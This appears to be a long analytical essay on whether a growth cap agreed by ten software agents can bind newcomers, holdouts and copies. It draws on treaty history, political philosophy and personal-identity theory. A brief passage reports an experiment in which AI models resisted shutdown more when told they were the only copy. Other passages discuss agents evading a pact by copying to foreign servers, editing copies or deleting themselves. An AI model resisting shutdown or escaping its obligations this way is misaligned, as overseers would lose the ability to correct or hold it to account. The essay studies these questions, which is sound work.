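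FAO describes an alternative in which newcomers buy quota from existing members. The founders get a return on their sacrifice and the newcomer gets a worthwhile share, but developing countries that are just starting to fish far from home may not be able to pay. *Transboundary Fishery Management* proposes dividing profits by a "population monotonic" scheme, in which no member's share shrinks when another joins. An entrant can therefore receive at most what its entry adds to total profits. For Z, that might be substantial if it would otherwise have fished the stock from outside.

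Outsiders have damaged such arrangements. By 1995 NAFO was close to paralysis, partly because vessels from non-member states were taking fish it was trying to manage. Australia and New Zealand fared worse with orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish that can live for 150 years, on the South Tasman Rise. They agreed on a limit of 2,100 tonnes for the 1998–99 season, with no provision for anyone else. In the 1999–2000 season their own boats took almost 3,700 tonnes. By anecdotal reports, four other vessels, three South African-flagged and one Belizean-flagged, may have taken 6,200 more. Two years later the total catch was under 190 tonnes. It is hard to blame the outsiders alone, since the two partners had already exceeded their limits and accused each other of bad faith.

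### Making it costly to stay out

Osmani and Tol note that almost all environmental treaties have had a minimum-participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough parties have ratified it. If the ten agents' pact required all ten to sign, each would choose between 50 with the pact and 9.5 without it, so all would sign.

The clause has to cover departures as well, or an agent could sign, wait for the pact to start and then leave. The threat to dissolve the pact is also hard to believe, because if one agent left, the remaining nine could get 41.5 each by keeping the pact and only 9.5 by dissolving it.

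An eleventh agent that arrives once the pact of ten is in force cannot stop it by refusing to join, so it does better by staying out. It would get 100.5 outside the pact and 60.5 inside. The members could require that everyone alive at any time belong to the pact, but then the existence of a single locust could end it.

Members can instead attach a benefit that outsiders do not get. To keep a coalition of k together, it must be worth at least

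(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

to each member, again in units of b²/c. That is 31.5 for ten members and 84 for fifteen. The required benefit grows roughly with the square of the membership, because each agent that joins raises what everyone else could gain by leaving. A fixed reward that holds the founders may therefore fail after a few years of newcomers. Trade is more promising, since access to members' markets becomes more valuable as more agents join.

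### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known use of trade for this purpose is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Everyone benefits from the ozone layer whether or not they protect it, so countries had an obvious incentive to free-ride.

OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains how the parties dealt with countries that stayed out. They stopped importing the main controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. They also banned imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country outside the treaty would lose its supply at once, while members could phase the chemicals out gradually. Under UNEP's *Article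 4*, a non-party could escape the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway, so the bans pressed countries to meet the limits whether or not they joined.

According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about what the bans were for. Some had mainly wanted more countries to join, and others had wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The OECD found very few cases of factories moving.

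South Korea is the clearest example of a country that joined because of trade. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its own consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989 and needed its customers in member countries, which were considering a ban on goods made with CFCs. It joined in 1992.

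Trade measures alone did not persuade every country to join. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund to cover the costs of switching. India and China had said they would join only with adequate financial help, and the parties set aside an extra $80 million for them. Once they joined, the remaining non-parties had few countries left to trade with. The OECD calls this an accelerator, since each new member strengthens the incentive for the rest, but also says that nobody can separate the effect of the trade measures from that of the money.

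By 1997 the Montreal Protocol had 163 parties. The 24 countries outside it had about 120 million people in total, and most were newly formed or at war. They produced too little of the ozone-depleting substances to threaten the pact, and by 2009 ratification was universal, according to the WTO. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that the World Meteorological Organization credits the treaty with phasing out 99% of ozone-depleting substances and expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by the middle of this century.

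This case makes trade measures look somewhat more effective than they were. Companies found substitutes faster and more cheaply than they had predicted, so there was less to gain from free riding than there first appeared to be. Smugglers still moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year in the 1990s. The parties also never banned goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, because an expert panel concluded in 1993 that detecting the traces would cost far more than it was worth. A pact among software agents could easily run into the same obstacle, because finished code may not show whether the agent that wrote it kept to a cap on copying.

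### Agents that need nothing from the members

An outsider can depend on the members' trade, on their restraint, or on both. Korea depended on their trade. A free rider that makes everything it needs can ignore trade bans, but it still suffers if the pact collapses. Minimum-participation clauses, short pacts and the fear that many members will leave can therefore influence it, and modest terms can make joining worthwhile.

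None of these would restrain a locust, an agent that seeks to grow as much as it can, because it does not care whether the pact collapses. Selling it quota would not restrain it either, because it would buy as much room to grow as it could afford. Requiring members' consent to join would keep it out of the pact, but it could still run in a data centre.

Trade can still influence a locust for a time. Growth takes machines, electricity and paying customers, and while the members control enough of these, accepting the cap may be the locust's fastest way to grow. It would keep to the cap only until it could grow faster alone. In the earlier trade example, outsiders reached that point when they held a seventh of all resources. An agent with access to unclaimed resources could reach that point without trading. If the twelfth agent is a locust with its own power supply and customers, the ten can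 offer it only more machines.

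## Whether an agreement can bind agents that never accepted it

The ten signatories may have nothing useful to offer the twelfth agent, but they could still insist that it has to keep to the cap. They might mean that it is morally obliged to, that it is legally bound to, or that somebody can force it to. A thief whom nobody can catch still has a moral and legal duty not to steal, and a hostage can be forced to follow the kidnappers' rules without owing them anything.

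A short argument concludes that the pact puts no duty on outsiders:

1. An agreement obliges only those who consent to it.
2. Newcomers and holdouts have not consented to the pact.
3. So the pact does not oblige them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only duties that come from the pact. People have a duty not to poison a well even if they never signed an agreement, and if growing past the cap is wrong for a similar reason, outsiders must hold back too. The ten signatories can't rely much on this argument, because they competed for machines themselves until the day they signed. They need to explain why growth became wrong for others once they had given it up, or show that outsiders have in fact consented.

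### Consent by staying

The twelfth agent refused the agreement. The eleventh, which a programmer built after the signing, has neither accepted nor refused it, which leaves open whether its silence counts as consent.

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) is the classic statement of the view that only consent can put a person under a government. Locke holds that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement, because a grown son is as free as the father was. But the father can attach conditions to his land, and a son who wants it must accept them. Locke likewise argues that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even by lodging there for a week or travelling on the highway, tacitly consents to its rule and must obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts.

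If the ten owned the data centre, they could make the cap a condition of running there, and by Locke's standard the eleventh agent would accept it by staying. But for Locke, tacit consent ends when a person gives up the property, and he may then join another community or start a new one on unoccupied land. Someone who has joined expressly must normally remain a member for good. A pact on these lines would therefore bind its founders for life, but newcomers only until they found somewhere else to run. It would not bind the twelfth agent if that agent ran on its own machines. Locke thinks people may form a community without asking everyone else because the others keep all the freedom they had before.

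David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying shows consent only if a person believes he has a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot freely leave his country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and would have to leap into the ocean to escape the captain's authority. A newcomer that can run only in the ten's data centre is worse off than the passenger, who at least existed before he was brought aboard.

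Hume does accept one kind of tacit consent as fairly genuine, that of a foreigner who learns a country's laws and then settles there. An agent that could run in several places and chose this data centre after reading the cap would be like that foreigner. But such an agent can also leave when the cap becomes inconvenient, so a pact is least able to keep the newcomers whose tacit consent is most convincing.

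### Obligation without consent

Hume also rejects the premise that only consent can oblige. If people must obey governments because they promised to, one can ask why they must keep promises. Hume answers that society could not survive if they didn't. But society could not survive without obedience to governments either, so the same reason supports obedience directly and the promise adds nothing. Hume calls consent the best foundation a government can have, but thinks hardly any government has ever had it.

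By this reasoning, a pact could bind an agent that never signed it, provided the pact is as necessary as Hume thinks government is. A cap that prevents a ruinous war over machines might be that necessary, but a cap that protects ten agents' leisure would be much harder to defend to an eleventh agent that had to give something up for it.

Hume adds that newcomers must conform to existing institutions because human generations overlap. If one generation were replaced all at once by another, as silkworms are, the new one could choose its own government without regard to the old. Software agents might come close to this, because a developer could shut down one generation and start the next immediately. A developer could also add a thousand newcomers to a pact of ten agents, and it is not obvious why the thousand should be the ones to conform.

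In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson denied that one generation could bind another. He started from the principle that the earth belongs to the living in usufruct, meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but not use it up. If the dead could burden the land with their debts, it would belong to them. Using a French mortality table, he calculated that a society with 23,994 births a year would always contain 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution lapses after that time. He thought a power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a majority from using it.

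Under Jefferson's rule, an agreement expires when most of the adults who were alive at its start have died, so a pact among agents that do not die would never expire. Yet his reason for the rule, that the living have the same rights over the soil as those who came before, seems to protect newcomers whether or not the founders are still around. If the population doubled every week, ten founders would be a minority in just over a week, and all of them would still be running.

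Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), answered that the living have a claim only to the earth in its natural state. Their predecessors improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something for them, but no more than they received. A debt that paid for repelling an invasion, for example, benefits people not yet born. He also worried that without tacit assent, a society would have to pass every law again, unanimously, whenever a new member arrived, or at least get each newcomer to accept majority rule expressly. That would be unworkable for a population that gains members every minute.

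The ten-agent model of free riding illustrates how Madison's condition might work. An eleventh agent that stays out gets 100.5, against 10.5 if there were no pact, so the founders' restraint gains it 90. By joining, it would give up 40, which is less than it received. A locust also gains from the founders' restraint, because it finds idle machines. But the cap would take away everything it wants, and no earlier benefit could be large enough to justify that.

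The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly argued that people who benefit from others' cooperation owe a fair share in return. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), objects with the example of a neighbourhood whose residents take turns running a public address system for a day. One resident has enjoyed listening from his window but never agreed to take part. Nozick denies that he must give up a day when his turn comes, because people cannot create debts by handing out benefits nobody asked for. The objection seems right about the listener, but it is weaker as a defence of an outsider that moves into machines the agreement's members left idle, since that outsider seeks out the benefit.

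### What treaties can do to outsiders

Jefferson wrote that by the law of nature one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another. Nations have rules about when an agreement among some of them binds the others. Under article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party, without its consent. An obligation arises only if the parties intend it and the third state accepts it expressly in writing (article 35). Under article 36, a third state that stays silent is presumed to accept a right that the treaty offers it.

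A state that uses such a right must meet the conditions attached to it, rather like a guest at Locke's inn. The ten could open a reserve of spare machines to everyone on condition that users keep to the cap, and an outsider that used the reserve would accept that condition. An outsider with plenty of machines could do without the reserve and so would not be bound.

Article 38 also allows a treaty rule to bind third states if it becomes custom, which requires a general practice that states accept as law. The UN's International Law Commission set out how this works in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). General custom binds every state except a "persistent objector", a state that opposed the rule clearly and publicly while it was forming and has kept up its opposition.

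The exception lets a holdout that protested from the beginning escape a custom, but not a newcomer that arrives after the custom has formed. In the Commission's words, "there is no such thing as a subsequent objector rule". On the consent argument this is backwards, since the newcomer never had a chance to object.

A small pact is unlikely to produce a custom. The International Court of Justice has held that state practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. A cap on growth would certainly affect fast-growing outsiders, and if enough of them objected, no custom would form. Even a pact that nearly everyone had signed might not create one, since its members might be keeping to the cap only because they had signed.

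Under a 1978 convention on state succession, a former colony is not bound by its old ruler's treaties merely because they once applied to its territory, but it can join most multilateral ones by giving notice. When part of an existing state breaks away to form a new one, the old treaties generally continue to bind it. This distinction roughly follows consent, since a colony's people had no say in the treaties, while those of a seceding region may have had some. The distinction was controversial, and the convention did not get the 15 parties it needed to enter into force until 1996.

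Even former colonies inherit some obligations. Independence does not by itself change their boundaries or end limits on land use that a treaty attached to the territory for other states' benefit. A restraint agreement could attach its cap to machines in the same way, so that anyone who acquired a machine would be bound by the cap.

### People born after a treaty

A person born in 1990 has never accepted the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), but cannot lawfully launch a private rocket from a member state without that state's permission. Article VI makes states responsible for national activities in space, including those of private bodies, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise them. The treaty binds the state, which binds the person through its own laws, so new generations are bound without being asked to agree. This leaves open why the person should morally obey the state,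 but the legal obligation does not depend on the answer.

States can keep this control even where they have no territory. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids them to claim sovereignty over any part of space, but under article VIII the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew wherever they go, much as a flag state does with a trawler.

The ten agents in the data centre are not states and have no jurisdiction over anyone, so they would need the backing of an owner or a government to bind an eleventh. If the programmer who built the eleventh agent lives in a country that has accepted the cap, that country can require the agent to comply as soon as it starts running, and can hold the programmer responsible. Newcomers inside a signatory's jurisdiction are therefore easier to bind than holdouts are under treaty law, because the newcomers don't have to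 consent.

No one can bind an agent that is outside every signatory's jurisdiction. A human founder who wanted to escape a country's space laws would have to move their company abroad, while an agent could copy itself to a server in a non-member state in minutes. The registry rule covers space objects launched from a member state. It is much less clear what would happen if one of Hanson's seeds landed on an asteroid, built a colony there and sent out seeds of its own. No state would have launched or registered the new seeds, and the nearest state able to supervise them might be light-years away. A member state can also withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, which would release everyone under its jurisdiction.

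### Nozick's independents

Members of an agreement might be entitled to use force against an outsider even if the outsider has no duty under it. The best-known argument for this is in Nozick's account of how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

Nozick imagines people without a government who hire protective associations to defend them and punish those who wrong them. One association comes to dominate a region, but a few "independents" refuse to join and enforce their rights themselves. Suppose an independent decides that one of the association's clients has robbed him, and sets out to punish the client by a method that often convicts the innocent. Nozick thinks the association may stop him, because anyone may resist punishment by an unreliable procedure, and clients can ask the association to resist on their behalf. Its clients' consent gives the association no authority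 over the independent, and it claims no right that an individual lacks, though it is stronger than anyone else in the region.

Nozick allows bans on some risky acts, on condition that those who gain safety compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. A ban on every risky act would leave people with very little they could do. He also considers letting people take risks and pay for any harm they cause, but one difficulty is that this leaves fear uncompensated. If anyone could assault anyone else for a price, people would be afraid even if nobody ever attacked them, and no attacker would pay for their fear.

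For example, people who forbid an epileptic to drive must make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by contributing to taxi fares, because most people may drive and life is hard without it. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers. The cheapest way to compensate the independents is usually to protect them against the association's own clients and charge them no more than they would have spent on protecting themselves.

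A restraint agreement fits this argument only partly. Nozick's independents threaten to violate innocent people's rights by punishing them. An agent that outbids the ten for a machine makes them worse off but takes nothing that was theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later wrote that a society should demand by force only respect for a set of negative rights (rights against interference). Those rights do not include protection from a more efficient competitor.

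The members' case is stronger if they expect the outsider to start stealing once it is big enough. But Nozick suggests that others may not forbid an act that would be harmless without a further decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong. Most growing agents could rely on this limit, but a locust might not. If its designers fixed its goals so that it would take whatever it could, it would make no real decision between growing and stealing. Inspectors who could read its goals might show this, which would be hard to do for a person.

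The members may also have a claim over unowned resources. Nozick keeps a version of Locke's rule that someone who takes unowned things must not leave others worse off. Under this rule, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. An outsider that seized every unowned star would probably break the rule, but so would a pact whose members claimed all the stars in order to leave them untouched.

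### What members would owe a holdout

Suppose that nine agents in the ten-agent model have signed and the tenth free-rides. The nine get 41.5 each and the holdout gets 81.5. If the nine could force the holdout to hold back, all ten would get 50. The holdout would lose 31.5 and each member would gain 8.5, so a payment of 3.5 from each member would cover the holdout's loss and leave all nine better off.

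Such a payment would also leave the holdout with 81.5 and the members with 46.5, and every member would then wish it had refused to sign. The amount owed depends on what counts as a loss. Compared with the 9.5 it would have had without any pact, the holdout has lost nothing. Nozick instead compares a person with others in their normal situation. Since everyone else also lives under the cap, the members would owe the holdout roughly what a member gets and no more. Refusing would then bring no advantage, although a holdout that gave the pact no right to restrain it might reasonably ask why the members' situation should count as normal.

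An agent could also exploit compensation by announcing that it was about to make a thousand copies and asking the members to pay it not to. Nozick discusses a neighbour who plans an ugly building only to sell his promise not to build it. He thinks people may refuse to pay for that, since they would be no worse off if the neighbour had left them alone. The rule is sensible, but to apply it the members would have to know whether the agent really wanted the copies.

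The anarchist economist Murray Rothbard disputed nearly every step of Nozick's argument in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. One of his objections is that if people may use force against someone who merely might harm them, they can lock up almost anyone. Rothbard would therefore permit force only against an actual or clearly imminent attack. A pact that followed this rule might act too late. Outsiders that double every day go from 1% of all resources to half in about a week, and by the time the outsiders attacked, the members might be unable to resist.

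Rothbard also doubts that anyone can know what compensation would be enough. An independent who hates the idea of a state may have lost something that free protection cannot replace. A locust is in the same position, because only more growth would compensate it for less growth. If full compensation is a condition of restraint, the members could never restrain the outsiders they have most reason to fear. The members could avoid this problem by treating a locust like the man playing Russian roulette, whom nobody has to compensate, but that assumes that its growth threatens others' rights.

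In a conversation in the late 1960s, Rothbard argued to Nozick that even a minimal state, which is supposed only to protect rights, has to violate them in order to exist. Eric Mack's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia, Individualist Anarchism vs. Minimal State* examines how Nozick tried to answer this. Part of Nozick's reply is that the association does only what anyone may do, but that means the independent may do it too. The twelfth agent could regard ten armed signatories as a serious risk and, if it were strong enough, forbid them to enforce their pact. Nozick's argument gives the majority no better claim than the holdout, so whichever side is stronger will act on its claim. The argument can show that it is permissible to make an outsider comply, but not that the outsider has a duty not to resist.

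### Consent that a maker designed in

The makers of new agents, unlike the parents of human children, could build them to sign the agreement. Every new agent in the data centre might read the cap, accept it sincerely and never want to leave. None of them would be a non-signatory, but it isn't clear that consent they were built to give would mean anything.

People tend to give little weight to the consent of a party that the other side created. After Japan set up the state of Manchukuo in north-eastern China in 1932, the new government signed an agreement allowing Japanese troops to stay. Few other countries took this as evidence that Manchukuo wanted the troops there. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a treaty if another negotiating state deceived it or bribed its representative, and a treaty signed under an unlawful threat of force is void. These rules assume that the state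 had a will of its own, which the fraud or threat overcame, but an agent that wants what its maker designed it to want has no earlier will to appeal to.

However, design cannot invalidate consent by itself, or much human consent would be invalid too. Parents and schools shape what children value, and Locke still counts the grown child's choice as free. A more promising test is whether the agent would have refused different terms. Suppose the ten offered a newcomer a pact that required it to work for them without limit. If it would sign that as readily as the cap, its signature shows only what its maker wanted. If it would reject that pact and can explain why the cap is better, it has exercised at least some judgement, even though that judgement came from its maker. Hume's condition also applies, because an agent that expects its maker to shut it down for refusing is like the passenger on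 the ship.

If the members discount consent because it was designed into an agent, consistency requires them to discount designed refusal too. A programmer who disliked the pact could, for example, build agents that sincerely refused it. No newcomer's answer would then settle whether it has a duty, and the members would have to rely on reasons that do not depend on consent, such as Hume's appeal to necessity or Madison's appeal to debt.

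Whether a newly created agent's consent is valid may matter very little for getting it to comply. An agent that reliably wants to keep to the cap will do so either way. It might have a grievance against a maker that made it prefer its own confinement, and still never exceed its share of the machines.

The pact can rely on the consent of a new agent's maker instead of the new agent's own. A signatory, which was free to refuse, can promise to create only agents that will keep to the cap. Similarly, under the Outer Space Treaty, a state answers for companies founded long after it joined. A copy of a signatory raises a further question, because its original did make a choice. The eleventh agent's programmer never signed, so unless the programmer or the machines the agent runs on fall under a member's jurisdiction, nobody has promised anything on its behalf.

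## Whether a promise binds the copies of the agent that made it

The fourth agent's three copies all remember reading the cap and signing the agreement, and they still have the reasons that persuaded the fourth agent to sign, but none of them existed when the agreement was signed. The eleventh agent can say that nobody asked it to sign, whereas a copy that says the same has to disown something it remembers doing.

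### Promises after a division

Philosophers worked on this problem before anyone could copy an agent. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. His body is dying, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into each of his brothers' bodies. Two people wake up, each with Parfit's character and apparent memories of his life. If only one half had survived, Parfit would have survived with it, as people do when a stroke disables one hemisphere. But he cannot be both of the people who wake up, because they might meet years later and not recognise each other. There is also no reason why he should be one rather than the other.

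Parfit answers that he is neither of the two resulting people, and that this hardly matters because he has "relation R" to both. This relation consists of memories, intentions, character traits and other psychological links, direct or in overlapping chains, with the right kind of cause. Parfit holds that relation R is what matters, so dividing is about as good as surviving.

If a promise bound only an agent identical with the one that made it, a signatory could cancel its promise by dividing. It could move to two new machines at once and wipe the old one, leaving no original to hold to the promise. We could say that the original promised and the copy did not only if the original were still running, as it usually is when software is copied. Parfit agrees with the philosopher David Wiggins that a criminal could hardly escape responsibility by arranging to divide.

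Parfit thinks one can defend either the view that past commitments never bind anyone or its denial. He finds it plausible that a commitment weakens as the links between the person who made it and their later self weaken. Someone can clearly promise to help "you and all your later selves", but a promise that "I and all my later selves" will help is open to the objection that people can commit only themselves. A pact signed on behalf of "me and all my copies" would face the same objection.

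This argument does little to excuse a fresh copy from the promise. The copy has the same links as the original to the agent that signed, so any excuse available to the copy is also available to the original. A copy saved on the day of signing and started fifty years later would have closer links to that agent than the original would after running for those fifty years.

The later work that bears most closely on promises is about punishment. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, imagines a repentant murderer who divides into two people, Lefty and Righty. If only Lefty had survived, he would deserve the full punishment, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could reduce what Lefty deserves. The same is true of Righty, so the total deserved punishment doubles. After ten rounds of division, 1,024 people would each deserve the full punishment for a single murder. Pummer treats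 this as a puzzle for people who believe in deserved punishment, since dividing adds no wrongdoing. Sebo (2015), in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, goes further and argues that people can be liable for past acts even if they are not the agent who did them.

Some promises, such as a promise not to attack neighbours, can bind every copy in full without causing trouble. A debt is different, because if two copies each repaid a loan of 100, the lender would receive 200. The natural solution is to let the lender collect from either copy until it has its 100. A cap on growth resembles both kinds of promise, because it forbids an agent to take more than its share but also allows it to take that share.

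### Three rules and four difficult cases

A pact could treat copies in one of three ways. Under an inheritance rule, a copy is the same party as the agent it came from and has whatever duties that agent had when it was copied. Under a fresh-start rule, a copy is a new party and is not bound until it signs. Under a maker rule, whoever makes a copy is responsible for what the copy does.

| Case | Inheritance rule | Fresh-start rule | Maker rule |
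|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made just before signing | Copy is free | Copy is free | Nobody answers, as the maker had promised nothing |
| Backup from before signing, restored later | Copy is free | Copy is free | Whoever restored it answers |
| Copy edited to stop caring about the pact | Copy has a duty it will ignore | Copy is free | Whoever edited it answers |
| Signatory restores an old backup, then deletes itself | Copy is free | Copy is free | Nobody is left to answer |

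The fresh-start rule, under which a promise does not bind copies of the agent that made it, fails every time. It would also let a signatory escape its promise by making an ordinary copy and giving the copy all its machines. The rule is attractive because it lets each copy decide for itself, but a copy that starts with a signatory's reasons will probably decide as the signatory did.

Suppose the fourth agent copies itself an hour before it signs. The two are nearly indistinguishable, but the copy comes from an agent that had not yet promised anything. Pummer discusses a person who is about to divide into two people, Lefty and Righty, and intends Lefty to rob a bank and Righty to give money to charity. Righty might deserve punishment for coming from a person with that intention, but not for the robbery. Similarly, if the fourth agent copied itself to keep one version free of the promise, the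 copy shares in the bad faith but has not broken a promise.

The other signatories can account for what a copy uses without claiming that the copy has a duty. They can require each agent to declare its copies and backups before signing, and count whatever those use against the agent's own share. If an agent's share is ten units and its copy takes four, the agent may take only six, but this method can't offset anything the copy takes beyond ten.

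A restored backup that predates a promise has not forgotten it, unlike a person who loses the memory of promising. Forgetting does not normally release a person from a promise, and Parfit thinks that mere loss of memory is not enough to excuse a criminal either. The inheritance rule is hard to apply to the backup because the same file seems to give different results depending on where it runs. If the fourth agent overwrites itself with the backup, it seems to be the same agent with a gap in its memory. If it runs the backup on the next machine, it seems to have made a new agent that never promised. The maker rule avoids this difficulty, since restoring a backup is something a signatory does after signing. If a hosting company restores it, the company is responsible, which is useful only if the members can reach the company.

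Parfit's sliding scale seems to apply to edited copies, because a thoroughly rewritten copy has few links to the agent that signed. But an edit could remove only the copy's concern for the pact. If that were enough to release the copy, the promise would bind only agents that still wanted to keep it. Parfit grants that people may talk of new selves insincerely, and that nobody need believe a man who blames his past self for a bank robbery he committed this morning.

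In one of his examples, a young Russian who will inherit large estates plans to give the land to the peasants, but expects his ideals to fade. He therefore signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he later begs her. A signatory could take a similar precaution by giving the other members a veto over any edit to its concern for the pact. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that earlier saved states of a digital mind might approve or veto later changes to it. A version saved on the day of signing would be a natural choice for this role. Without such a safeguard, the inheritance rule would give members a legitimate complaint if an edited copy broke the pact, but no way to make it comply.

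Both the inheritance rule and the maker rule fail in the last case. Hardly anyone would die to free an heir from a contract, but an agent that regards a copy as its own survival gives up very little if it stops running. There is some evidence that the existence of other copies affects how AI models respond to shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an experiment in which Palisade Research told models that a computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again if it shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more after being told this.

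The obvious remedy is for the members to claim the deleted agent's machines, just as creditors can collect before the heirs do when a person dies in debt. Or they could let the copy keep the machines on the condition that it accepts the cap.

### Who counts as one party

Arbel and colleagues describe a legal version of this problem. If an AI agent creates 17 copies of itself to fix a home internet connection and something goes wrong, a court has to work out which AI did it. They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because people cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do.

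Their example is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her property to Betty before anyone can seize it. The law then has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

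By this test, copies that share a goal are one party however many machines they occupy. Penalizing one of the fourth agent's copies would be useless if that copy could pass its holdings to the other two. But the test would be a bad way to decide who has promised what, because it would treat the edited copy as a separate agent. The test is also hard to apply. Arbel and colleagues point out that someone may copy only a model's weights (the numbers set in training), the weights and instructions, or the whole conversation so far as well. Two instances can also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

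Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property and make contracts, and an action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. If an A-corp signed the pact, the agents inside it could copy, edit and delete themselves without changing who was party to the agreement. A signatory could not escape by deleting itself, because the machines would belong to the company. This comes close to giving software agents the flag that fishing vessels have. It depends on courts and a register, though, and a person who owned one A-corp could presumably set up ninety more. The parties to the pact would then have to decide whether each new company was entitled to its own share.

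### Shares per head and shares per lineage

That question arises even if every copy inherits the cap and keeps to it. Suppose the ten signatories may use 100 units of computing power between them, or ten each. One of them makes 90 copies, so there are now 100 agents.

| Rule | Copier's lineage | Each agent in it | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any copying | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal share per head | 91 | 1 | 1 |
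| Equal share per lineage | 10 | 0.11 | 10 |

If each agent gets an equal share, the copier's lineage ends up with 91 units and nobody has broken the agreement. Even a single copy would have raised its holdings from ten units to just over 18. The other nine would then have good reason to copy themselves too, and the race for machines would become a race to make copies. If all ten made 90 copies, there would be 910 agents with 0.11 units each, and every lineage would be back at ten units.

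An agent might gain an advantage from copies before making them. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* considers the philosopher David Lewis's view that when one person divides into two, both existed before the division and shared a body. In its example, six people are about to divide a pie, and one announces that she will split into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, a hundred people already share her body, and all of them would enjoy the whole pie. If she got it, the other five would lose 160 units of enjoyment and the hundred would gain 3,100. The paper presents this as an absurd result for anyone who accepts Lewis's view and wants to maximise happiness person by person.

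On Lewis's view, the promise binds the copies because they were present at the signing and signed too. But the view would also let the copier claim 91 shares on the day of the signing. The problem may be allocating shares by headcount rather than Lewis's view, since Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, defends that view against another critic who says it has strange ethical consequences.

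Giving each lineage one share, however many copies it has, removes the incentive to copy for gain. Pummer's reasoning about punishment does not count against this rule, because every copy can inherit the full duty to respect the cap, but the total of 100 units is too small for each of them to inherit ten.

### Copies with interests of their own

The 90 copies did not choose to exist, and the lineage rule leaves each with 0.11 units. They might be able to run on that, but slowly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect a digital mind's subjective time to increase almost in proportion to its hardware, at least at low speeds. If the original had used all ten units to run its own mind, each of the 91 minds would now run at a ninety-first of the original's earlier speed and experience about four days of subjective time per calendar year. Some minds might not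 fit into so little memory.

If the copies can suffer or have interests that matter morally, this is a serious objection. Shulman and Bostrom propose a principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. A copy could therefore ask why it gets 0.11 units when the seventh agent, which never copied itself, gets ten. Bostrom and Shulman reply in their later paper that equal status does not always require equal treatment. They suggest, for example, that a society might limit the political power of copies that someone mass-produced illegally, so that there is less to gain from making them. That may be a good reason for the rule, but the copy is still worse off because of what its maker did.

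Shulman and Bostrom test such restrictions by asking whether people would accept them for themselves. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, they think, societies would limit reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. A pact could require a similar bond for copies. Suppose a copy needs one unit to live decently, and its maker must set that unit aside before creating it. A lineage with ten units could then never have more than ten members, and the 90 copies who might object would never be created. The drawback is that this turns a limit on resources into a limit on reproduction.

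Voting raises the same problem. If the signatories can change the cap by majority vote and every agent has a vote, the copier and its 90 copies have 91 of the 100 votes and can abolish the cap. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share its vote with its copies, which would give each of the 91 agents 1/91 of a vote.

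Sharing a vote is reasonable while the copies agree. After some years, one copy may disagree with the other 90 about nearly everything, and they will outvote it every time. If agents were counted by their goals, the dissenter would get a full vote and ten units, but any signatory could then gain votes and machines by editing its copies to disagree with it. Letting the dissenter leave with 1/91 of the lineage's units and vote would be safer. Its share would still be small, but the other copies could no longer vote on its behalf, and the total number of units and votes would not grow.

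### Loyalty among copies

Copies might also be more trustworthy than other agents. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that uploads copied from one person could coordinate where strangers could not. A "superorganism" here is a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

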